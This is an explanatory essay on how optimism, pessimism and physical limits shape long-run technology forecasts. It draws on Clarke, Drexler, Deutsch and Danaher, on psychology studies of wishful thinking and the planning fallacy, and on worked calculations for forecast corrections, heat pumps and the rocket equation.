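# Optimism, pessimism and physical limits in long-run technology forecasting

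## What optimism, pessimism and realism mean in a forecast

Long-run technology forecasts estimate, a decade or more ahead, what machines and industrial processes will be able to do, what they will cost and when they will arrive. Governments use them to choose research programmes, and companies use them to choose investments. Because nobody has yet built the devices, readers often judge a forecast by the forecaster's character. An optimist expects fusion power or a crewed Mars landing soon, a pessimist expects it late or never, and a realist claims to set feeling aside and look at what physics and engineering allow.

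An optimistic forecast is one more favourable than the evidence supports. People also use "optimism" for a temperament or a policy, but neither of those is a forecasting error. Suppose the evidence gives a new battery chemistry a 10 per cent chance of reaching the market within ten years. A cheerful researcher who estimates 10 per cent has made no mistake, while one who estimates 40 per cent has made an optimistic forecast, whatever their mood. A company that accepts the 10 per cent estimate can also pay for ten such projects without making a mistake, because one success would cover the cost of all of them. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent.

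Pessimism can likewise describe a temperament, a policy or an estimate. A gloomy person can also estimate 10 per cent for the battery. A city that builds its sea wall for a flood expected once in five hundred years follows a pessimistic policy without believing that the flood is coming. A pessimistic forecast is an estimate less favourable than the evidence supports, perhaps 1 per cent for the battery. Temperament can affect the estimate. For example, psychologists use the term desirability bias for judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, but a forecaster's cheerfulness does not prove that this has happened.

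"Favourable" can also mislead. Someone who dreads a new weapon and expects it ten years too early has made a forecast that is favourable to the technology, but they expect it to make the world worse. In such cases it is clearer to say which quantity the forecast got wrong and in which direction, for example that it expected the technology to be too early, too cheap or too powerful.

### Why realism is not the midpoint

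Realism in a forecast means trying to let only evidence and constraints move the estimate, whatever outcome the forecaster wants. A realistic estimate need not lie halfway between those of the enthusiasts and the sceptics, because one side can be far from the truth. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket carrying a payload to the Moon and back would need a million tons of take-off weight for every pound of payload. Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer and early advocate of space flight, put the correct figure at very roughly one ton per pound in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter that a website republished in 2017 as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*.

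The average of the two figures is about 500,000 tons, which is too high by a factor of 500,000. A geometric mean, the usual way to average numbers of such different size, gives 1,000 tons, which is still too high by a factor of 1,000. The evidence supported the extreme answer, and may even have supported a lower one. The Saturn V rockets of the Apollo programme weighed about 3,000 tons at take-off and brought home a capsule of some 12,000 pounds, which is a quarter of a ton per pound if the whole capsule counts as payload.

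The midpoint also depends on who is arguing. If another critic had said a hundred million tons, the geometric mean of the highest and lowest figures would have risen from 1,000 to 10,000 tons without any new fact about rockets. Averaging is sensible when people err independently and nobody can see how they reached their numbers, but here the calculations were published and could be checked. The correct answer can also be the most pessimistic one. If an inventor claims that an engine puts out 120 per cent of the energy it takes in, and a physicist replies that it cannot exceed 100, a realist accepts the physicist's limit rather than settling on 110.

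### Clarke's two failures

Clarke accepted Campbell's mathematics but not his assumptions. Campbell had assumed a path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Hermann Oberth and Robert Goddard, the pioneers of rocket theory, had published better results years before. Clarke called this kind of error a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has the relevant facts, or could find them in a library, but does not accept the conclusion they lead to. He attributed most of the famous claims that aircraft and spacecraft were impossible to failures of nerve.

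In a failure of imagination, a forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive one that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke described this failure in a companion chapter, republished as *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never know what stars are made of. Within half a century of his death, they were working it out from starlight with the spectroscope. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked people who hoped to harness its energy. He did not know of a nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start. Uranium fission does, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago five years after his death.

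The two errors call for different remedies. A contemporary could have caught Campbell's error in 1941 by checking his calculation. Nobody could have told Comte about the spectroscope, but he could have written "not by any known method" instead of "never". A forecast worded that way stays true after a new method is discovered, and it tells the reader what kind of discovery would change it.

Clarke believed that failures of nerve were the more common of the two, and that too much imagination was much rarer than too little. His evidence can't support this, because he chose quotations that had turned out badly and did not count the sceptics who had been right or the enthusiasts whose machines were never built. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the research group Arb's scores for Clarke's own forecasts. Of those Arb found in his non-fiction that looked thirty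 years or more ahead, it judged 129 correct, 148 incorrect and 48 ambiguous. Some of the incorrect ones were plainly too hopeful, including a 1949 prediction of robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

Many of Clarke's ideas about what could exist were sound, but he got the dates wrong. In a talk on life in 2001, given in about 1970, he expected that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera, keyboard and microphone, on which people could read any newspaper in the world. Households did get one, fifteen to twenty years later than he said. He also thought ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

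### The possible, the achievable and the desirable

Clarke drew a sweeping lesson from the history of rocketry: "Anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice", however hard it is, if people want it enough. He was combining several questions that a forecaster needs to keep apart. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made nanotechnology widely known, separated them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) into what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable. Natural law determines what is possible. What is achievable depends on present tools, on money and competition, and on which intermediate steps pay for themselves. What is desirable is a question of values, which technical measurements cannot answer.

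Drexler compared technical progress to a race in which natural law fixes the finish line. A forecaster can hope to say where that line is, but cannot predict the runners' pace or path. Drexler later condensed the idea into a law, which appears in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." The same idea underlies what he calls exploratory engineering, which uses established science to show that a device nobody can yet build would work. A passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler* describes the field's subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

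This claim is strong on where the physical limits are, but the movement of technologies towards them is only a tendency, with large exceptions. For example, airliners today cruise at about the speed of 1960s jets. Much faster flight is physically possible, and Concorde offered it for 27 years, but too few passengers would pay for it.

Forecasters can also misjudge where the limits lie. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has a chapter on what nanotechnology will not do. *Limits and Downsides* acknowledges that people have often mistaken the limits of their own technology for the limits of the possible. It argues that real limits still exist, and predicts that nobody will build a spacecraft faster than light or a cable twice as strong as diamond. It also says that current science may be wrong about some limits but remains the best information anyone has, which seems right. Past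 mistakes are a reason to check whether a cited limit applies only to current technology or to any possible technology, but they don't justify ignoring limits in general.

### Three kinds of limit

A physical limit is a bound that follows from a law of nature, given stated premises about the device. For example, a telephone call through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, has to travel a little over 71,500 kilometres up and down at the least, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The reply takes as long, so a caller waits at least 0.47 seconds for an answer, however good the electronics are. This limit depends on the satellite's orbit as well as the speed of light. If the satellite is directly overhead at 550 kilometres, the trip up and down takes under 0.004 seconds.

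An engineering limit is a bound set by known materials, designs and manufacturing, and better engineering can move it. Clarke's example is Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who spent much of his life and £17,000 of government money on mechanical computing engines that he never completed. The engines broke no law of nature, but according to Clarke, the workshops of the time could not cut gears precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, a biographer wrote that the machine would "doubtless" remain only a theoretical possibility for ever.

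Classifying a limit correctly takes evidence, as Babbage's case shows. In 1991, London's Science Museum finished a working version of one of his calculators, to tolerances that craftsmen of his day could have met. Lack of money and quarrels may have stopped him as much as machining did. If so, the limit was partly economic, meaning one set by cost, output or construction time.

A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering described a more purely economic limit. He argued that even if an aeroplane could cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, only a man rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. This was reasonable for the aircraft of the day, but larger aircraft, better engines and far more passengers to share the cost removed the limit.

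A physical limit gives a forecaster a durable bound. The minimum delay on a call through a geostationary satellite is the same now as it was in 1970. But nobody could have predicted from the speed of light alone when, or whether, companies would launch large networks of low-orbit satellites. Predicting a date requires further information, such as a rate of improvement or a construction schedule. A limit also doesn't give people a reason to want the technology. Foresight Institute makes this point about the technology it favours, saying that its benefits are not automatic and depend on what people do.

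### Deutsch and Danaher on optimism

The physicist David Deutsch sees a much smaller gap between what is possible and what is achievable than Drexler does. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of knowledge can keep people from achieving it. He argues in the book that if some transformation of matter stayed out of reach no matter what anybody knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature, and so a law of nature or the consequence of one. Any transformation that no law forbids must therefore be achievable with the right knowledge.

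*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* concedes that the principle sounds like a tautology (we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it), but replies that it has substance because it denies any other barrier. The reply is fair, since the principle excludes, for instance, the belief that nature offsets every human success with a hidden harm. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, calls that belief a "dark, neo-religious fantasy".

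Deutsch's principle is not a forecast. He calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and he accepts that people may lack the time or wealth to do something they know how to do in theory. He writes that the expectation of success for the Moon landing President Kennedy promised in 1962 "was not a judgment of probability", because the project depended on solving problems that nobody had yet encountered.

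Deutsch's favourite illustration is a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the king may die, or the prisoner may escape or think of a trick. Each is unlikely, but any one of them would save him. If he has ten independent ways out, his chance of survival is about 40 per cent when each has a 5 per cent chance of working, but only about 5 per cent when each has a half per cent chance. Deutsch's principle is equally true in both cases, and the forecaster's task is to find out which one applies.

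In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism in terms of values. It is a stance, meaning a set of beliefs a person is committed to over time, that gives technology a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. In its strongest form, the good is certain to prevail by a long way, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for that. In its weakest form, the good may prevail by a little, with technology as an important help. Danaher rejects the looser idea that an optimist need only expect improvement. If the world is bad and everyone gets one extra ice cream a week, the world has improved, but there is still little to be optimistic about.

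Danaher argues that a techno-optimist has to defend four premises: what the facts are or will be, which values count, that the facts are good by those values, and that technology is a main reason why. A technology forecast bears on the facts and on part of the claim about technology, but not on the values. Even when they argue about the facts, optimists and critics may be citing different quantities. Danaher recounts an exchange over aluminium drinks cans, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Both sides' figures can be correct, because optimists cite the weight of one can while critics cite the total aluminium used in cans, which has fallen only if the number of cans has grown less than 6.7-fold.

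Danaher considers five objections to techno-optimism. Some critics dispute its values, and some say that people adapt to every gain and want more. Others argue that growth will exhaust the resources it depends on, or that technology achieves little without good institutions. He takes most seriously the objection that hope about future technology is irrational because nobody can know the relevant facts more than a few years ahead. He cites Michael Keary's complaint that climate models assume smooth technical progress, although past progress was uneven. Danaher answers that the same ignorance undermines confident pessimism. That is true, but it leaves the forecaster with a wide range of possible outcomes and no reason to favour either the optimistic or the pessimistic end.

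He then defends a modest, "agency-based" optimism. He argues that it is at least possible for technology to help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on collective effort. Because people who believe they can succeed try harder, he says, they should cultivate that belief and act on it. In support, he cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could affect the outcome tended to do better. Applying this finding to whole societies is a big extrapolation. If it does hold there, however, belief becomes one of the causes of the outcome being forecast, which makes it harder to separate a hopeful policy from an honest estimate. A conditional forecast avoids this problem, for example by giving a 60 per cent chance of success if the programme gets its funding and 5 per cent if it does not. A supporter can then campaign hopefully for the money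 without changing either estimate.

### Who gets to be called a realist

Nearly everyone in these disputes considers themselves a realist. Danaher ends by describing his modest optimism as "a realistic stance". Vaclav Smil, the energy scholar whom many readers take for a pessimist, says he is neither a pessimist nor an optimist but a scientist. In 1941, Campbell thought he was correcting an "over-optimistic" claim about Moon rockets. A sceptic may fairly object that people use the word "realist" to praise their own views.

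Calling a person realistic is usually uninformative, but the word is useful for describing work that somebody else can check. Such work gives the quantity and its units, the premises about the device, the law or data applied to them, and the arithmetic, so that a reader who dislikes the answer can identify which line is wrong. Richard Woolley, who became Britain's Astronomer Royal in the 1950s, told the press that space travel was "utter bilge", but gave no calculation that anyone could check. Campbell printed several pages of analysis that was out by a factor of a million, and any reader with Goddard's 1919 paper on rockets could have shown him where he went wrong.

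## Checking whether hope or fear has moved the estimate

Psychologists have tested for desirability bias since the early 1950s, mostly with card games in which chance alone decides the result. In these games, wanting an outcome makes people much more likely to predict it but hardly changes the probability they give it. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and wishful thinking is only one possible cause. A forecaster needs more than one check, because a method that detects wishful thinking can miss an error in planning.

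### What wanting an outcome does to a prediction

Most of the experiments follow a design that Marks used with children in 1951. Each child heard what share of the cards in a pack had pictures, said whether they really expected to draw a picture card, and then drew. In some packs a picture card won a point, and in others it lost one. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61 per cent of the students expected a marked card when it won points, and 48 per cent when it lost them.

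Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, pooled the experiments on adults. In 12 samples with 841 participants, the odds that someone predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they did not. If half of a group would predict an outcome they did not want, about 69 per cent would predict it if they wanted it. When experimenters instead asked how likely the outcome was, wanting it had almost no effect, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations in nine samples with 286 participants.

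A yes-or-no question forces people to choose even when the evidence is evenly balanced. The bias toward the hoped-for outcome tended to be largest for packs in which exactly half the cards were marked, where a player loses no accuracy by picking that outcome. A player asked for a probability can give the share of cards that are marked. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

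Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, looked for the bias in stated probabilities and mostly failed to find it. In four experiments, people saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two more, people read about contests, such as two firms bidding for a contract. Making one side more appealing did not make readers think it more likely to win, although promising them a prize if it won raised their estimates slightly. In the last experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it did not. Both groups thought such a move about equally likely.

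Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge a given body of evidence. A 1999 experiment by Klein, described by Krizan and Windschitl, fits this explanation. Participants stood to win $15 if a particular one of two strangers won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. Participants who had heard nothing about the contest showed no bias, but those who knew who had won the first round were biased, apparently because they used that result to support the outcome they wanted.

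Few experiments have used tasks closer to real forecasting than the card games. Krizan and Windschitl could pool only five, and found a small average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. In two of them, people the experimenter had put on arbitrary dart-throwing teams rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammates in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. Technology forecasters choose most of their evidence themselves, so the lack of bias in the card games is only weak evidence that their forecasts are unbiased.

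### Optimism about one's own plans

People also tend to think they will be luckier than others. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events, including owning a home, living past 80 and getting lung cancer, compared with those of their classmates. On average, the students rated their own chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student could have been right, but the group's average rating could not, because differences from an average cancel out. Chan and Feldman repeated a related study of Weinstein's in 2020 and found the same tendency, though weaker, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Why it won't happen to me*.

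Hope may not be the cause of an optimistic estimate. According to *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, people overestimate how likely they are, compared with others, to experience common events, and underestimate how likely they are to experience rare ones. This makes them look optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones. But it also makes them too pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones, which wishful thinking would not explain.

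For technology forecasts, the more important error is the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, give the example of the Sydney Opera House. Estimates in 1957 had it opening in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Such cases do not show what people really believed, because promoters may give low estimates on purpose to win approval. Buehler and colleagues therefore compared students' predictions about their own ordinary work with the time it took.

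| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School tasks | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School projects, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The averages leave out projects that were still unfinished when the researchers stopped counting, so the true delays were probably longer. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, about a week less than the students took, although with only 33 students that gap could be due to chance.

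The students seem to have believed their predictions. In the study of school and other tasks, the researchers told some students that the purpose was to check their accuracy, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74 per cent sure of finishing their school tasks on time, and 37 per cent did. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7 per cent were about past experience and only 3 per cent were about what might go wrong. People can make this mistake without strongly wanting to finish early, because a list of planned steps leaves out unplanned delays.

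AI agents make a similar error. *BAGEN* (2026) tested language models on puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse tasks, and had them predict how much more of their computing budget they would need to finish. In all 20 combinations of model and task, and at every stage of the work, more estimates were too low than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. A user can measure and correct this error without knowing whether the model wants to finish early, which would be hard to establish.

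### Depressive realism

If hope can mislead people, gloomy forecasters might be more reliable, and an experiment that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979 appeared to support this. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button, and then a light either came on or did not. The button had no effect. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* reports that mildly depressed students were better at noticing this, while the others consistently overestimated their control. The idea that depressed people judge their control and performance more accurately became known as depressive realism.

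A test with a useless button cannot distinguish good judgment from a habit of reporting little control, since both lead to the right answer. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) used a similar task but gave some participants a button that partly worked. Among 246 online workers and 134 students, they found no link between depressive symptoms and either accuracy about control or overconfidence. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, though the researchers suspect that anxiety was the cause.

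InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes that it is debatable whether this counts as a direct replication, but there were earlier signs that the effect was fragile. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes work in which the effect appeared only when the pauses between trials were long and the light came on often. During the pauses nobody could press the button and the light never came on, which gave people some reason to think that pressing mattered. The people who were not depressed may therefore have been reasoning correctly. Nobody in these experiments forecast a technology, but the results give no reason to trust an estimate because a gloomy person made it.

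### Overconfident pessimism

Some pessimistic forecasts come from overconfidence rather than mood. In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Luke Muehlhauser describes scientists who agreed with him that the future is very hard to predict, then confidently told him that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. He argues that these claims are inconsistent, because someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive cannot rule out the next few decades.

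Suppose a scientist is 90 per cent sure that a technology will not arrive within 50 years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, it must be about 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 475, which is a strong claim about a supposedly unpredictable event. Another scientist might think the wait could be anything from 5 to 500 years, and consider 5 to 50 as likely as 50 to 500. That scientist would put the chance of arrival within 50 years at 50 per cent.

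A forecaster could reply that ignorance alone does not determine the answer, because spreading the probability evenly over every year from 5 to 500 gives only a 9 per cent chance of arrival within 50 years. But this spread makes a wait of 400 to 500 years more than twice as likely as one of under 50, and the forecaster should have a reason for that. Muehlhauser's argument shows that a distant date needs evidence just as a near one does, not that the technology is near.

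Muehlhauser's best example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wright presumably hoped he was wrong. Muehlhauser thinks Wright could not see how to solve the problem and mistook his ignorance for evidence that the solution was far away. Long delays are also easier to predict for steady engineering work than for problems that need a new insight. Muehlhauser quotes Armstrong and Sotala, who gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come.

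Confident pessimism is sometimes justified. One reader of the essay pointed out that we can safely rule out near-light-speed travel for the near future, because engineers know what every practical form of propulsion can do and all fall far short. Muehlhauser also withdrew his accusation that the scientists were overconfident, because he had not seen how their other predictions turned out. Like Clarke's collection of quotations, lists of failed negative predictions leave out the sceptics who were right.

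To counter this kind of pessimism, a forecaster can imagine that it is twenty years from now and the technology exists, then explain how people built it. The forecaster can also estimate the earliest and latest plausible dates separately, with different reasons for each. Ranges that people are 80 per cent sure of generally contain the truth only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Soll and Klayman raised that to nearly 60 per cent by having people estimate the two ends in separate stages.

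### Four checks on an estimate

The simplest check is to reverse who benefits. Suppose a researcher gives their own battery chemistry a 40 per cent chance of reaching the market within ten years. They can imagine that a rival owns the same chemistry, with the same test results and funding, and that its success would end their own project. If their estimate drops to 20 per cent, something other than the evidence is affecting at least one of the figures. The check does not show which figure is wrong, because the researcher may be unfair to the rival.

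People who estimate again with the preferred outcome reversed may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A better test gives the same file to two people with opposite interests, much as the experimenters did when they offered prizes for opposite outcomes. Funding and effort have to stay the same in both versions, because a wish that leads to more effort can reasonably raise the estimate. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner who trains harder because they want to win. Reversing the outcome cannot detect bias in how the file was assembled. It also does not correct the planning fallacy, since a plan can leave out delays no matter who owns the project.

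A forecaster can catch a biased selection of evidence by holding good and bad news to the same standard. People tend to find a research claim less convincing when it has bad implications for themselves. Suppose ten tests of the battery produced five good results and five bad ones, and two tests in each group have serious flaws. A hopeful researcher who looks for flaws only in the tests with bad results will discard two of them and keep five good results against three bad. Checking all ten tests leaves three of each.

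The forecaster should write down what counts as an acceptable test before seeing any results. For a battery, this includes the number of charging cycles, the size of the cell and who measured it. The same standard should apply to predictions that something will not happen, which can sound cautious even when nothing supports them. But using the same standard for both does not help with unpublished tests, and a standard that is too strict will exclude good evidence on both sides.

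A company can also have one person decide how much a success would be worth and another estimate how likely it is. This helps prevent estimates from being adjusted to justify a decision, because the estimator has no decision to defend. The estimator may still know what the boss hopes to hear or feel loyal to the team. The dart-throwing experiments found a bias even between newly formed teams.

Outsiders can be too pessimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict how long someone else would take to finish a computer tutorial, the average answer was 8.5 days. The students doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The outsiders were more likely to consider past delays and possible problems, but their estimates were no more accurate. A company is better off asking the project team and an outsider for separate estimates, and finding out why they differ, than assuming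 the outsider is right.

The last check is to record the direction of past errors as well as their size. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance to events that happen half the time is off by 20 percentage points, and so is one who gives them 30 per cent. Both get the same score if direction is ignored, although they need opposite corrections.

Estimates can become less biased without becoming more accurate. The thesis students' best guesses were on average 21.6 days too early, and their worst-case guesses only 6.9 days too early. But the average error was about 23 days for both when early and late errors are counted alike. The worst-case guesses were less biased because more of them were too late, which offset the early ones in the average.

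A record of errors has to include predictions that something would not happen, and it needs enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. If early and late finishes were equally likely, at least eight projects out of ten would still run late about 5 per cent of the time. Even a long record can show only that a forecaster leans in one direction, not whether the cause is hope, poor planning or deliberate underbidding. Someone who forecasts decades ahead may retire before there are enough results, so it helps to record intermediate steps as well.

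### Correcting a completion date from past overruns

Knowing about past delays is not enough to correct an estimate. Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished before predicting when they would complete the computer tutorial. These students still expected to take 5.3 days and took 6.3. Another group also had to describe how they could end up finishing the tutorial as close to the deadline as usual. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Sixty per cent of this group finished by the day they had predicted, compared with 29 per cent of students given no such help, although the average size of the error was about the same in both groups.

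Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, found that people who knew they tended to run late did not make less optimistic predictions. A structured procedure based on their past completion times reduced the bias in three of four studies. The procedure uses a base rate, which in this case is how long similar projects took compared with their original estimates.

Suppose the battery company wants to build a demonstration plant, and its engineers estimate it will take 40 months. The company has finished nine similar projects and has records of the original estimates. Dividing the actual time by the estimated time for each project gives these ratios, in order of size: 0.95, 1.10, 1.20, 1.25, 1.40, 1.50, 1.60, 1.80 and 2.50. Eight of the nine projects ran late. The middle ratio is 1.40, so the corrected estimate is 40 × 1.40 = 56 months.

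The nine past ratios also give a range, because they divide the scale into ten intervals. If the new project is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of them. It therefore has an 80 per cent chance of falling between the lowest and highest past ratios, or between 38 and 100 months. A ratio of 1.00 falls in the second interval, so the chance of finishing within 40 months is only between 10 and 20 per cent.

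The engineers may object that the worst delay should not count because a flood caused it. Without that project, the middle ratio falls to 1.325 and the corrected estimate falls only slightly, to 53 months, but the top of the range falls from 100 months to 72. People readily explain away their own delays as unusual, as the students Buehler and colleagues studied did. If the company leaves out projects with unusually bad luck, it should also leave out those with unusually good luck. Keeping both is usually safer, because something unusual may happen to the new plant too.

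The company also has to avoid correcting the same error twice. Suppose the engineers added 25 per cent for delays this time but had not done so in earlier estimates. Their unpadded estimate was then 32 months, and the correction gives about 45 months, not 56.

No multiplier works for every kind of project. Buehler and colleagues' students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted for a thesis, 1.8 times for school tasks and 1.2 times for a computer tutorial. Memory is also a poor substitute for records. The students doing the tutorial remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial 2.7 days early when they had one week and 4.9 days early when they had two. Relying on their memories would have made their predictions too pessimistic.

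### The argument from motive

If a forecaster would gain from being believed, that is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong. A battery company that predicts cheap batteries wants investors, and a scientist who predicts a disaster may want a grant. Critics often dismiss forecasts for this reason, but the same argument would count against the critics, who may work for a competitor or have a reputation for scepticism to protect.

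People may expect the outcome they want for reasons other than bias. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may also come to support a candidate they already expect to win, or that the same information may shape both their preference and their prediction. Similarly, someone may buy shares in a battery company because they have studied the technology and think it will work.

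A forecaster's motive matters most when nobody can check the reasoning and readers have only the forecaster's word. Suppose the evidence so far gives a battery a 10 per cent chance of success. Its maker has a 95 per cent chance of announcing that it will succeed if that is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. The announcement should therefore raise a reader's estimate only to about 12 per cent. If the announcement came instead from an independent laboratory, with a 95 per cent chance of making it if true but only a 20 per cent chance if false, the estimate should rise to about 35 per cent. The maker's interest makes its announcement nearly worthless as evidence, but is no reason to lower the estimate below 10 per cent.

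When a company publishes its calculation, readers can check the inputs that most affect the result. Suppose the battery company spends $57 per kilowatt-hour on all the cells it makes, including those that fail inspection. Assuming that 95 per cent of cells pass, it predicts a cost of $60 per kilowatt-hour of usable cells. If only 80 per cent pass, as at similar factories, the cost comes to about $71. The company's interest in a low figure is a good reason to check the pass rate, but the forecast is too low only if fewer than 95 per cent of the factory's cells pass.

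## Calculating what physical law permits

For many technologies, a law of physics sets a limit on performance that takes only a few lines to calculate. The forecaster names the quantity and its units, finds the law that bounds it, states the assumptions about the device, computes the ideal limit and divides it by present performance. The result is the headroom, the largest factor by which the device could still improve while the assumptions hold. When lower values are better, as with the energy a task uses, the forecaster divides present performance by the limit instead.

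The performance of a heat pump that warms a house through radiators can be measured by the heat it delivers per unit of electricity. The second law of thermodynamics limits this to the absolute temperature of the delivered heat divided by the difference between that temperature and the outdoor one. If the radiators need water at 45°C (318 K) and the outdoor air is at 0°C (273 K), the limit is 318 ÷ 45, or about 7.1. A pump that delivers 3.5 units therefore has a headroom (the limit divided by current performance) of 2.0. A forecaster who used the living room's temperature, 20°C, instead of the water's would get a limit of 14.7 and a headroom of 4.2. Both figures would be too high, even with the right law and correct arithmetic, because this pump has to heat water to 45°C.

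### Rockets and the mass ratio

A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. If a rocket of 1,000 kilograms throws out one kilogram at 3,000 metres per second, conservation of momentum gives the rocket about 3 metres per second in the other direction. Once it has burned half its mass, the same kilogram of gas adds 6 metres per second, because there is less rocket left to push. Adding up all these gains gives the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published in 1903:

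Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, v_e is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at take-off and m₁ is the mass once the propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it) has been used up. Because of the natural logarithm, each increase in Δv equal to v_e multiplies the mass ratio m₀/m₁ by about 2.7.

The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and a launcher loses roughly another 1.6 kilometres per second to gravity and drag, so it needs a Δv of about 9.4. For a given Δv, the exhaust speed determines the mass ratio. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) measured an exhaust speed of about 1,000 feet (0.3 kilometres) per second for the ordinary powder rockets of the day. By firing smokeless powder in a strong steel chamber with a tapered nozzle, he reached just under 8,000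 feet (2.4 kilometres) per second.

| Exhaust | Speed (km/s) | Mass ratio to reach orbit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary powder rocket, 1919 | 0.3 | 25 trillion |
| Slightly better than a model rocket today | 1.0 | 12,000 |
| Goddard's steel chamber | 2.4 | 47 |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 3.0 | 23 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, with no losses | 5.7 | 5.2 |

At a mass ratio of 12,000, a rocket that weighed one ton when empty would weigh 12,000 tons at take-off, and that one ton would have to include the tanks, engines and payload. Even a full drinks can, which needs no engine, has a mass ratio of only about 27. Synapse's *The Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* calculates that at a mass ratio of 8.5, propellant makes up 88 per cent of the take-off mass, which leaves 12 per cent for everything else. Rockets with several stages drop their empty tanks on the way up to avoid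 accelerating dead weight, but staging cannot bring the take-off mass below the payload multiplied by the ratio in the table.

Tsiolkovsky, in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), looked for the chemical reaction that releases the most energy per kilogram of exhaust. Hydrogen burning in oxygen releases about 16 million joules per kilogram of water formed. If all of that energy became motion, the vapour would leave at 5,700 metres per second. He admitted that this figure was slightly too high, because some of the energy goes into warming and evaporating the cold liquids. Silicon burning in oxygen releases nearly as much energy, but the product is not a gas, so it cannot expand through a nozzle. He calculated that a rocket whose propellant weighed three times as much as the rest of it would almost reach orbital speed, ignoring losses to gravity and air resistance.

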